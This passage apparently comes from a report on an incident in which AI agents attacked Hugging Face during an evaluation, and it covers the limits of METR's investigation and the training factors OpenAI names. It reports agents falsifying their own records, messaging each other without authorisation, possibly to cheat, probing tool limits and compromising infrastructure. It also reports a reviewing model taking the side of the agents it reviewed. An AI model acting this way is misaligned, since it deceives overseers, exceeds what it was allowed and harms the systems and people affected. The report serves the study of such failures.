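The messages and actions are direct evidence of what the agents did, but the agents' motives can only be inferred, because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced its choice. The records were also not entirely reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. However, every case METR found was an obvious small-scale test.

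METR also depended heavily on AI for its analysis, because the transcripts were too long for people to read in six days. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and found that this model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The analysis may therefore be too charitable to the agents. METR could not question the research model. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI also limited the period under review, which excluded earlier message boards and the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems.

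The evidence that the group as a whole had a motive is even weaker. Agents sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", but their aims only partly overlapped. For instance, the coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face when the attack failed to help with its own project, while hundreds of other agents carried on.

### What training may have contributed

The score in the July evaluation was not used to train the agents, but rewards from earlier training may have shaped their behaviour. OpenAI reports that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the research model. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI says this may have made the model more likely to try similar methods in the evaluation.

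Unauthorised communication also increased during that training run. OpenAI believes it began when agents generalised from multi-agent training, where they are allowed to delegate work and message each other. If so, training meant to improve teamwork also taught agents to look for teammates when they were supposed to work alone. Agents could also have learned to communicate because it helped them cheat. Comparing the model with one trained the same way but without multi-agent tasks would help distinguish the two explanations. METR's investigation did not cover the causes in training.

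The software and instructions around a model also mattered. In a later test on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's software and system prompt, which the July agents didn't have, could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Because the test changed both, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the system prompt alone.

OpenAI is expanding its use of rewards for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from others. A reward for stopping could discourage agents from persisting with impossible tasks, as the July agents did, but it could also teach them to give up on tasks that are difficult but possible. To avoid this, the grader has to know which tasks are impossible, but ExploitGym's developers had not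 been able to identify them all in advance.
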